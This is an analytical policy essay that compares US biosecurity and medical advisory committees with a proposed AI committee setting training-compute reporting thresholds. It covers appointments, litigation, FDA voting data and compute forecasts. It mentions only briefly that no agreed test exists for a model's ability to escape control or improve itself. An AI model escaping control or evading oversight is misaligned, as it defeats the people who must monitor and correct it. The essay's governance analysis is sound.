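Only four projects reached the group, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*. In 2018 the group received two bird-flu projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted, and it accepted them with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. It rejected the enhanced-pathogen research in two other projects, which were referred in 2019 and 2024, and the agency did not fund that research. The group changed or blocked something in every project it saw, which suggests it took its task seriously.

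It is unclear whether four was the right number. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the phrase "reasonably anticipated". It found that the framework allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations" and left HHS with no assurance that it was seeing every project it should, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. GAO recommended a clear standard for the phrase.

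Biosecurity researchers also criticised the group's secrecy. HHS did not publish the members' names or their full reasoning, so outsiders could not check for conflicts of interest or learn how the group weighed risks against benefits. HHS still withholds the proposals it did not fund, although the rejected projects would show most clearly what the group would not accept. The danger of publishing some technical details is a weak reason for hiding names and general arguments. The secret threshold for AI models in Executive Order 14409 creates a similar problem.

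### A wider rule, then a suspension

In 2022 the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, how well the framework worked. NSABB (2023) recommended widening it in several ways:

- Reviewers should consider what a germ could become, even if it was not a potential pandemic pathogen to begin with.
- The government should drop the blanket exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance.
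- Researchers and their institutions should help identify risky projects, instead of leaving this to the funding agency.
- The government should publish more about how it reviews projects.

Most of these changes concerned which projects the reviewers would see. Congress had already left that decision to the president's staff. The U.S. Code's *Federally-funded Research with Enhanced Pathogens of Pandemic Potential* requires the White House science office to define the covered research in a single policy and review the policy at least every four years.

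The resulting policy came out in May 2024. Researchers would assess their own projects first, their institutions would check the assessments, and federal departments would review the most dangerous work. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The order also called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

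Agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The HHS group had only ever reviewed four. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a pause is not a review and the order covered far more kinds of research. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so much of the paused work may never have belonged under the 2017 framework. The main change was in the rule and in how cautiously agencies applied it, since research is unlikely to have become ten times more dangerous.

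### The 2026 policy and its missing review body

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible, helping it evade treatment or bringing back an extinct one. The policy bars federal funding for research that seeks or risks such an outcome and could seriously harm society, but allows funding, after a review, for research that only has the potential to do this.

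| | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies a project | The funding agency | The researcher, in a signed statement; the institution certifies it and the agency checks it |
| What is covered | Enhanced germs that could cause a pandemic | Any biological agent, if one of the seven outcomes could seriously harm society |
| Who reviews it | A group inside HHS, whose members' names HHS did not publish | One independent body, which must name its members and report publicly every year |
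| Effect of the review | A recommendation to the funding agency | A recommendation to the funding agency, within 90 days where practicable |

A researcher who deliberately files a false statement can lose federal funding for up to five years, which encourages people to report doubtful cases. But reporting a project means extra paperwork, months of waiting and the risk of a ban. People can also easily disagree in good faith about what the wording means. According to 虎嗅网, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

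The policy's best new feature is an audit. Each year the review body may check a random sample of up to 25% of the statements in which researchers said that their work was not covered. Suppose five of those statements are wrong. If the body checks a quarter of all the statements, the chance that it finds at least one of the five is about

1 − 0.75^5 ≈ 76%

If it has the staff to check only 1%, the chance falls to

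1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 5%

The policy sets no minimum, so the audit's value will depend on the body's budget. Even a small audit would help, because officials could use each mistake it found to see which part of the definition researchers were misreading.

Funding agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review body. In December, ASPR still listed no members and no 2026 reviews. ASPR says on its website that a federally funded research centre will run the body, and that it will provide details "at a later date". The 2025 suspension continues until the body exists and agencies have issued their guidance.

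The missing committee is therefore holding up research. The EU's scientific panel on AI also started late, but no training run had to wait for it. A law that required a committee's approval before each large training run would let a government stop AI development just by failing to appoint the members, whereas a law that only required notice would not.

Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board whose decisions funding agencies would have to follow. Five of its nine members would be scientists from outside government (U.S. Senate, *Senate Report 118-264*). Paul reported the current version from committee in September 2025 (U.S. Senate, *Risky Research Review Act*, 2025), but it does not appear to have become law. The HHS group's record gives little reason to think that it needed binding votes. The funding agency followed the group's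 advice on all four projects, and the doubts are about projects the group never saw.

### Who controls the referrals

Biology's record suggests that whoever writes and applies the referral rule holds much of the power, because a committee can judge only the projects referred to it. The record does not prove this, because nobody has published a list of the projects that should have reached the HHS group but did not. Very few scientists may have proposed such work. Even so, the auditors' inability to rule out missed cases is a serious fault.

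The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee was also advisory, but it had more influence for most of its existence. It drafted the original rule and voted on each proposed change, and for years its members could choose protocols for public discussion. An AI committee that could recommend a new compute threshold or ask about a training run below the current one would have more influence than one that only reviewed the models sent to it.

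A compute threshold avoids some of the disagreement over what counts as "reasonably anticipated", because two honest officials should get roughly the same answer from the same figures. A rule based on expected capabilities would require developers to judge whether a run is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a dangerous model. The funding agencies made the same kind of judgment, but developers would have a stronger financial interest in the answer. A law that uses such a test should also include a compute threshold as a backstop and require audits of runs that developers did not report.

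Governments enforce most of these biology rules through public funding, which is an important limit on the comparison with AI. An institution that took NIH funding for recombinant DNA research had to follow the guidelines in all such research, including privately funded projects, or risk losing its grants. AI companies mostly train models with private money, and losing a government contract would hurt them less than a university would be hurt by losing its grants. Reliably requiring developers to report training runs therefore takes a law that applies to private developers directly.

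Congress never passed a law of that kind for biology. In 1977 its members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, several of which would have extended the guidelines to industry, but none reached the floor of either house. Many companies cooperated anyway. By 1983, 51 had registered their biosafety committees with NIH, and some had asked it to review their plans for producing insulin and other proteins on a large scale. Talbot does not explain why they cooperated, but several cities and states had made the guidelines compulsory, and NIH approval probably reassured the public.

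The 2026 policy leaves the same gap. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report risky privately funded projects once a year, but the government concedes that it needs new legislation to stop such research everywhere. AI would be easier to cover in one respect, because risky biology can take place in thousands of laboratories, while the Bureau of Industry and Security thought in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds.

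## US medical panels whose advice has legal force or great weight

When the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of unpaid medical experts, rates a test or treatment highly enough, most American health insurers must cover it free of charge. The Task Force is therefore closer to a binding committee on AI than the biology committees were, since they could only advise the agencies that funded research. Formally, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which deals with vaccines, and the FDA's committees on drugs and other medical products also only advise. Since 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has replaced all of ACIP's members and appointed half of the Task Force.

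### Ratings that oblige insurers to pay

The Department of Health and Human Services created the US Preventive Services Task Force in 1984, and Congress wrote it into law in 1999. Its 16 members serve staggered four-year terms. They choose a topic, review the research, publish a draft for comment and vote on a grade for the service. An A means they are highly certain of a substantial net benefit, and a B means they are at least moderately certain of a moderate one. More than 40 services have an A or B, including screening for lung and breast cancer.

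The grades were only advice until the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Congress then required insurers to cover any service the Task Force graded A or B, starting at least a year after the grade, instead of listing the services itself. A legislature that let a committee set the compute threshold would give it the same kind of power. Congress also required the Task Force's members and their work to be "independent" and, as far as practicable, free of political pressure.

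Braidwood Management, a wellness business with about 70 employees, sued along with other employers and individuals who objected to the coverage rules. It wanted to leave certain drugs out of its health plan and charge employees for some other services. It mainly argued that the Task Force's members held their posts unlawfully.

### Why the members are lawful appointees

The US Constitution has two classes of officer, principal and inferior. The president nominates principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress can let department heads appoint inferior officers on their own. The Senate had not confirmed the Task Force's members, so their appointments were valid only if they were inferior officers.

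Two lower courts ruled that they were principal officers. The appeals court reasoned that the members could not be free of political pressure and also work under a political appointee. In the Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc* (2025), six of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's argument for the majority went like this:

1. The members exercise significant government authority, because since 2010 their grades have bound insurers. That makes them officers. When they only gave advice, they were not.
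2. An officer is inferior if someone the Senate has confirmed directs and supervises the work.
3. The health secretary appoints the members. The power to appoint normally includes the power to dismiss at any time, and Congress did not clearly take that power away by calling the members "independent".
4. The secretary can also review a grade before insurers have to act on it, and declare that it is not "in effect".
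5. The members therefore cannot make a final decision that the secretary opposes. They are inferior officers, and the secretary can appoint them.

The majority also had to show that Congress had given the secretary the power to appoint the Task Force's members. The 1999 law only lets the head of an agency inside HHS "convene" the Task Force. Kavanaugh read "convene" to include appointing the members, and relied on an older reorganisation plan that moved the agency head's functions to the secretary. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by two others. He argued, among other things, that the Task Force was not in the part of HHS that the older laws put under the secretary's control.

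Kavanaugh interpreted the promise of independence narrowly, as mainly protecting the members from undue influence by their own universities, hospitals and professional associations. The secretary cannot order the Task Force to give an A or a B. But Kavanaugh explained that a secretary could get rid of an unwelcome grade by asking the members to withdraw it, dismissing those who refuse, and then asking their replacements.

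The Biden and Trump administrations both defended the appointments, and the ruling kept the free coverage in place. This was a victory for supporters of preventive care, because a win for Braidwood would have let other employers challenge every grade since 2010. But the government won by establishing that the secretary had more control over the Task Force than Congress's wording suggested.

### The Task Force after the ruling

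The next month, HHS cancelled the Task Force's July 2025 meeting without explanation. It was the first such cancellation in the panel's 40-year history, according to AcademyHealth, an association of health researchers. A government shutdown prevented the November meeting, and HHS postponed the one planned for March 2026.

The panel was also shrinking, because Kennedy did not fill the seats of five members whose terms ran out in December 2025. Scientific American reported that he told a Senate committee in April that the panel had been "lackadaisical and negligent" and that he wanted more specialists on it. In letters dated 11 May, he dismissed its two leaders, John Wong and Esa Davis (Newsday, 2026). He wrote that he wanted to prevent doubts about whether the panel's later decisions would be valid (HealthDay, 2026). By then, half the seats were empty. Luhby notes in *RFK Jr. terminates heads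 of preventive services task force amid overhaul* that the leaders would normally have helped vet new members.

Kennedy appointed eight new members in September, including a children's cancer doctor, a radiologist, a gastroenterologist and a specialist in health finance, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026). Many doctors worried that he had chosen specialists over experts in preventive care and general medicine, as Stein (2026) reported in *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members*.

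Their worry is reasonable, because specialists mostly see people who are already ill or at high risk, while the Task Force decides what is good for healthy people. Suppose a test finds 90% of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 10% of people without it. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the disease, the test flags 90 correctly and 90 wrongly. Among 1,000 people of whom one has it, the test flags about 100 wrongly and at most one correctly. A doctor who has seen the test work well in the first group could easily overrate it for the second.

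The Task Force finally met on 19 and 20 November 2026, for the first time since March 2025. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) gives the members credit for asking whether each service did healthy people more good than harm. Its criticism is mostly of the officials around them:

- Some members told The Washington Post that HHS officials had edited the panel's recommendation on cervical cancer screening, for instance by removing references to race and ethnicity. Members asked to put the text out for public comment again, but learned that HHS considered the changes editorial.
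- Officials chose three outside speakers, who took up the first two hours of the second day. All three disclosed advisory relationships with drug companies. HHS maintains that the talks have no influence on the panel's topics or results.
- All 16 members now serve under waivers for conflicts of interest. Previously, HHS asked candidates to sell the investments that caused the conflict.

Nothing so far suggests that Kennedy has blocked or dictated a grade, but the gap in meetings still had a large effect. Insurers still had to cover the services that already had an A or B, but for 20 months the Task Force could not meet to add a service or revise a grade. A draft on vitamin D and calcium has been pending since 2024.

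If an AI committee stopped meeting and the law kept the existing threshold in force, developers would keep reporting under an increasingly outdated rule. If the largest training runs grew four- to five-fold a year, they would be 10 to 15 times as large after 20 months. Officials might then receive far more notices than they needed.

### The vaccine committee's new members

ACIP advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The committee's recommendations also affect insurers, but only after the CDC's director adopts them. The Supreme Court cited this arrangement in Braidwood as an example of how a secretary can control what takes effect. For decades, doctors, insurers and state governments relied on the committee's advice.

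Kennedy, who was an anti-vaccine activist before he became health secretary, dismissed all 17 members on 9 June 2025. He said that conflicts of interest had damaged public trust in the committee. Two days later he named eight replacements, and he added others in the following months. The new committee soon changed several recommendations:

- In June 2025, it voted against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative.
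- In September, it replaced the broad recommendation of COVID-19 vaccines with advice that people decide individually.
- In December, it dropped the recommendation that every newborn get a hepatitis B vaccine, and left the decision to parents and doctors if the mother had tested negative.

On 5 January 2026, the CDC cut the number of vaccinations it routinely recommended for children. The committee, whose members the administration had already replaced, did not vote on the change.

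Medical societies and states began to bypass the committee. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule, and professional societies have spent more than a year trying to fill the committee's role, according to The Cancer Letter's *Cancer vaccine policy in limbo as CDC keeps canceling advisory meetings* (2026). California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations. The main association of health insurers promised that, until the end of 2026, its members would keep covering every vaccine the committee had recommended before September 2025.

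A doctor can follow a different medical society, but a developer would have to obey an AI committee's legal threshold even if it did not respect the members. If new members raised the threshold so far that nobody had to report, companies could still report voluntarily, and states could pass their own rules unless federal law stopped them. Neither would reliably give the federal government notice of a training run.

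### What the courts could repair

The American Academy of Pediatrics, the American Public Health Association (APHA) and other medical groups sued over the changes. On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy ruled largely in their favour, based on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires the government to balance the membership of such panels. According to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026), Murphy found that Kennedy had ignored this requirement and picked "distinctly unqualified" people. He blocked 13 of them from serving, set aside the new committee's votes and blocked the January cuts to the childhood schedule.

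The administration appealed only against the block on the 13 members. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer, Matthew Zorn, argued that the order had left the committee with too few members to hold a valid vote, and that Kennedy could not safely appoint more because the judge might block them too. The appeal judges also had doubts about the order, and Chief Judge David Barron said it did not explain why blocking the members was legally justified. Andrew Pincus, for the medical groups, replied that the block protected public health.

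The committee had not met since Murphy's ruling and had cancelled two meetings by the time of the hearing. In September, *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) described federal vaccine decisions as at a standstill. In November, *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026) reported that the disruption was still leaving questions open.

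So the court could undo the committee's votes but could not supply a working committee. Its ruling also came nine months after the dismissals. If a court spent that long considering whether an AI committee's members were qualified, several large training runs could start and finish in the meantime.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act's balance requirement applies to ACIP but not to the Task Force, which Congress exempted from the Act. As a result, the panel whose grades bind insurers has less protection against one-sided appointments than the panel that only advises. Congress probably did not intend this, and it could avoid the same problem with an AI committee by requiring balance and expertise in the statute that creates it.

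### How often the FDA departs from its committees' votes

The FDA asks its advisory committees about difficult cases, such as a new drug with serious side effects. The members vote after hearing from the company and the agency's staff, and then the FDA makes its own decision. Both the votes and the decisions are public, so researchers can count how often they differ.

*Association Between FDA Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers all 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015, on devices as well as drugs. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in about 83 cases, or 22% of the time. It was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases and more lenient in the rest. It departed more often when the committee was divided and when the question was about a product's safety rather than a new approval.

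*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers only drugs, across 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA granted approval after 97% of the votes in favour of a drug and withheld it after 67% of the votes against. By this count, the agency was much more likely to overrule a vote against a drug than a vote in favour.

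The two studies covered different products and decisions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The results also depend on when researchers stop counting, because a company can return with better evidence and win approval for a drug that the FDA first refused. In both studies, the FDA usually followed its advisers. The studies do not settle whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers when they disagree, and neither can show who was right.

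The best-known disagreement between the FDA and its advisers was over aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, ten committee members voted that the main trial was not good enough evidence that the drug worked, one was uncertain, and none voted in favour. The FDA approved it the following June because it reduced a protein in the brain, and three members resigned. The FDA had the legal power to overrule the committee, but the disagreement was public and the agency had to defend its reasons publicly. An AI committee's advice would have similar force if the committee voted publicly on a recommended threshold and the official had to explain any departure from it.

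The FDA also chooses when to consult its drug advisory committees. According to Daval and colleagues, their meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. An agency that expects unwelcome advice can avoid it by not holding a meeting, so a law that relies on an advisory committee should require the official to consult it before changing the threshold.

### Financial ties and votes

Many of the FDA's advisers have worked for drug companies, partly because the companies want the same experts. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict. Excluding people with conflicts would have made most votes on individual drugs somewhat less favourable, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting.

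A larger study found a clearer pattern. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analysed the votes of nearly 1,400 members from 1997 to 2011:

| Member's financial ties | Chance of voting for the company's product |
|---|---|
| Average member | 52% |
| Ties only to the company seeking approval | 63% |
| Seat on an advisory board of that company and no other | 84% |

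Members with ties to several competing companies showed no bias towards the one seeking approval. These findings are correlations, and a company may invite experts who already like its product to join its advisory board. A regulator choosing a committee would still want to know that a member who sits on the company's advisory board is likely to vote yes.

The two studies fit together better than they first appear to. Suppose that six members of a 12-member committee have ties only to the company. If each is 11 percentage points more likely to vote for it, the expected number of extra votes is

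6 × 0.11 = 0.66

which would rarely change a majority. If all six sat on its advisory board, the number would be

6 × 0.32 = 1.92

and two extra votes could easily decide a close case.

This evidence supports banning people who work for or advise a single developer from an AI committee. It supports more weakly a ban on everyone with any past link to the industry, and gives little support to dismissing a whole committee over conflicts. Kanter and colleagues found in a 2025 *JAMA* study that the share of ACIP members reporting a conflict fell from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, the year before Kennedy dismissed every member. He could have excluded the few members with conflicts from particular votes instead.

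### Supervising a committee without replacing it

Under Braidwood, a committee can lawfully bind private companies without Senate confirmation of its members, because a cabinet secretary supervises them. The secretary's power to dismiss members, which was half of the Court's argument, also allows a secretary who dislikes their judgment to replace them with people who will judge differently. If a statute gave a binding AI committee the same structure, the Commerce Secretary could replace its experts before a vote on the threshold and still present the result as the committee's view.

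Making the committee advisory would avoid the constitutional problem, since advisers are not officers, but it would not protect the members from dismissal. Kennedy removed all of ACIP's members even though the CDC did not have to follow their advice.

The Court's reasoning suggests a compromise. In 2021 it decided that certain patent judges were inferior officers because a superior could review their decisions, even though the government could dismiss them only for good cause. Kavanaugh relied on that case. Congress could therefore give an AI committee's members fixed terms and similar protection, and let the Commerce Secretary block a new threshold within 30 days by publishing reasons. The secretary would have the final say and take the blame for a bad decision, but could not replace the members without good cause. Because the Court has more recently been hostile to removal protections,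 this design is less certain to survive a legal challenge than it was in 2025.

Job security alone would not have protected the Task Force. Kennedy dismissed only two members before he appointed new ones. Most of the empty seats resulted from expired terms, and most of the lost time came from cancelled or postponed meetings. An AI law could let members stay until their successors take office, let the committee call its own meetings, and require officials to publish its recommendation exactly as approved. These rules would cost almost nothing, and a secretary who wanted a different threshold would have to overrule the committee openly.

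## What the deciders need to know, and where they would come from

To choose a good threshold, the committee's members need to know how much computing the most capable models take. Rules that keep the committee meeting and its members in office don't provide that information, and outsiders have mostly had to guess. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released this year took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of them had advanced the state of the art. McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimated the company's training compute, so a committee that had reviewed the American threshold in November would probably have used figures that were too high.

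### How many models exceed the thresholds

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, had identified 33 publicly known models trained with more than 10^25 operations and another 22 that might have been. Few developers publish their training compute, so Epoch calculates it from a model's size and data or from the chips and time used. When it has none of this information, it infers the compute from the model's test scores. When Epoch tested this last method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, a model estimated at 6 × 10^25 operations could have used anywhere from 2.7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26, a range that includes the American threshold.

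Two forecasts from 2025 suggest that the number of models above the thresholds will grow quickly:

| Forecast | Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) | Start of 2027 | not given | about 30 (10 to 80) |
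| The same | Start of 2030 | not given | 235 (61 to 528) |

Kumar and Manning expect the world's total AI computing to grow about fourfold a year, and they divide it between large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. Both forecasts rely on a database of notable models, so they leave out obscure ones, and they include models that no American or European law would cover. They also count a model and its fine-tuned versions as one model, while a law might count them separately.

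The forecasts for 10^26 now look uncertain, because developers have found other ways to improve models. In mid-2026, Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, still had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, possibly because it lacked their more efficient methods.

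Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would capture a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, so officials could plan their workload. Based on Grok 4, the threshold today would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

However, a moving threshold keeps the workload steady without controlling the risk. If one company trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and exempt nearly every other developer, even though their models would be as dangerous as before. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its owner may keep secret. An official could solve this problem by publishing a new figure once a year.

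### Capable models below the threshold

A capability that once required a huge training run gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a September 2026 study of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, which found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that it fell five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work that found rates from about 3-fold on one mathematics test to 24-fold on another.

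These studies measure the cost of using a model, not of training one, so a committee could not simply divide its threshold by 13 every year. But cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.49 times as much performance each year:

13 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 8.7

So factors other than hardware made a given level of performance nearly nine times cheaper each year. Better methods and smaller models probably account for most of that drop, and they also reduce the compute needed for training.

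If the compute needed for some dangerous capability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4.4 × 10^24 in three years, below both the EU and American thresholds. McCandlish expects such gains to speed up as AI systems do more of the research into training methods.

Several techniques also make training compute a less reliable guide to a model's abilities. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a trained model with relatively little extra compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model some of the large one's skill with only a modest training run. The European Commission partly addresses this by counting the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, but American definitions do not clearly include it. Developers also use large amounts of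 compute on experiments to find better methods, and none of that counts towards the final run.

A model can also improve after training by doing more computing on each question, which a threshold based on training compute does not cover. Since the first such "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way. That difference alone does not prove that reasoning models caused the faster growth.

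The compute figure Anthropic disclosed includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so it matches how California's SB 53 counts compute. Most of this year's Claude models therefore fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model, however capable they are. McCandlish's statement covers most of the models, but a commenter on the same post points out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute.

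Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although in 2024 it wanted California's officials to be able to raise the threshold but not lower it. The disclosure also weakens the advice Erben and colleagues gave the EU in 2025 to raise its threshold to 10^26, since some of the most capable models on the market could then have no longer been presumed to pose systemic risks.

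### Compute as a first filter

Training compute can be a good reason to ask for a report even if it is a weak guide to danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats compute thresholds mainly as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that developers can calculate training compute in advance, that it is hard to manipulate, and that it tracks performance more closely than parameter count or dataset size does.

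The right threshold also depends on what happens to the models above it. In April 2025 about 30 public models had exceeded 10^25 operations. If Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right, another 135 will have joined them by the end of 2028. Suppose an official needs two working days to read and check each pre-training report, and a full evaluation takes five people 20 days each. With 220 working days in a year:

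Reports: 135 × 2 ÷ 220 ≈ 1.2 years of one person's work

Evaluations: 135 × 100 ÷ 220 ≈ 61 years of one person's work

Over nearly four years, handling the reports would take about a third of one official's time, while the evaluations would need a team of 17. A government can therefore set a low threshold for reports even if it can evaluate only some of the models. If a law attaches both duties to the same threshold, as the EU's does, officials must choose between missing dangerous models and taking on more work than they can do.

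### Spending, test scores and predictive accuracy

A threshold based on a developer's total spending would catch much of what a compute threshold misses, because experiments, reinforcement learning and the large model from which a smaller one is distilled all cost money. The developer knows its past spending before a run starts, and auditors can check it. But a fixed sum buys more computing each year. If chips keep improving 1.49-fold a year, $1 billion will buy about 3.3 times as much computing after three years, even without better methods. A small team that copies published techniques could also build a dangerous model for far less than the threshold.

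Capability tests come closest to measuring what governments care about, but a developer cannot run them on a model that has not been trained. A law could use the previous model's results instead. For example, if tests showed that a company's latest model could break into a well-defended network without human help, the company would have to report every later training run above a fairly low compute threshold. This rule would miss new companies and sudden jumps in ability, so it would have to supplement a general compute threshold. It would also need good tests. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, Khan (2026) points out that there is no agreed way to measure a model's ability to escape control or improve itself.

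In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for industry-wide limits, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each token before seeing it. If it gives the n tokens that actually follow the probabilities p1 to pn, then

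perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between roughly three equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Under Pachocki's plan, each company would promise not to pass an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wanted to control the pace of development, a broader aim than choosing which runs to report, but a reporting rule could use the same measure. Its main advantage is that it reflects better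 methods as well as more computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at the evaluator METR who calls it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing his company's figures and listing the drawbacks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, the stage when it learns to write code and solve science problems. The measure therefore misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thinks companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

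A developer reporting before training can only forecast its model's perplexity from small trial runs, and officials can't check the forecast until pre-training is over. They would also need a secret test text, since a company could train its model on a known one. Perplexity would be a poor threshold on its own but useful to include in the report. If a developer's models kept doing better than it had forecast, officials would know that its methods were improving faster than expected and could look at its smaller runs.

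### Who can judge

Whoever sets the threshold has to follow all of this closely, and few people outside the companies can. According to Khan, a government lacks the access to models, up-to-date methods, and people as skilled as the developers' own that it needs to evaluate frontier models. It does have classified intelligence, weapons experts, and secure computers, but Khan notes that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements for using them on AI models do not yet exist in workable form.

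Pay is an obstacle to recruiting from AI companies. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at a little under $200,000 a year, and a senior researcher at a leading AI company can earn several times that, much of it in shares. Congress could exempt an AI agency from the scale, as it has for financial regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agency would probably still pay less than the companies, but it could attract people who want to do public work and can accept a smaller pay cut.

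The number of qualified people is also small. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so nearly everyone who has planned a very large training run has worked for one of them. Many still own shares in a former employer, have friends there or might want to go back. If a government excluded all of these people, it would have to rely on academics and officials who had never seen such a run, but if it appointed them freely, it would have regulators who could gain or lose a lot of money from their own decisions.

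Hiring experts does not solve the information problem either, because what a former employee knows goes out of date within months. The companies still decide what everyone else learns. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their figures despite saying that this helps competitors. Their reasons seem public-spirited, but each was also supporting a policy it wanted. McCandlish says that a threshold of 10^25 would affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because its training is more efficient. If so, the company is arguing against its own narrow interest, but McCandlish concedes that Anthropic cannot see its rivals' data, and the public cannot see it either.

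A legal duty to report on finished runs would reduce this dependence by giving a committee its own evidence for changing the threshold. Suppose every large developer privately sent officials the compute and test scores of each finished model, and the officials found that the compute needed for a certain score had fallen from 2 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^25 operations in a year. To keep covering models of that ability, they would have to lower the threshold to 30% of its old level. But a leak would reveal how efficient each company is, one of its most valuable secrets.

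### What the research finds about capture

Regulatory capture in AI policy is hard to measure, because few AI rules have been in force long enough to compare regulators' decisions with companies' wishes. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked people who had watched it from close by. They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry influences policy in the United States. The experts named these channels most often:

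- agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider (15 of 17 interviews);
- advocacy, such as lobbying (13);
- academic capture, when industry money and access shape research (10);
- control over the information that policymakers receive (9);
- the industry's prestige (7) and its influence on the media (7).

The experts mostly worried that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. This small study of expert opinion records which channels of influence people noticed, but it cannot establish how often each one changed a decision. Lobbying is also easier to notice than a regulator gradually coming to see things the way companies do.

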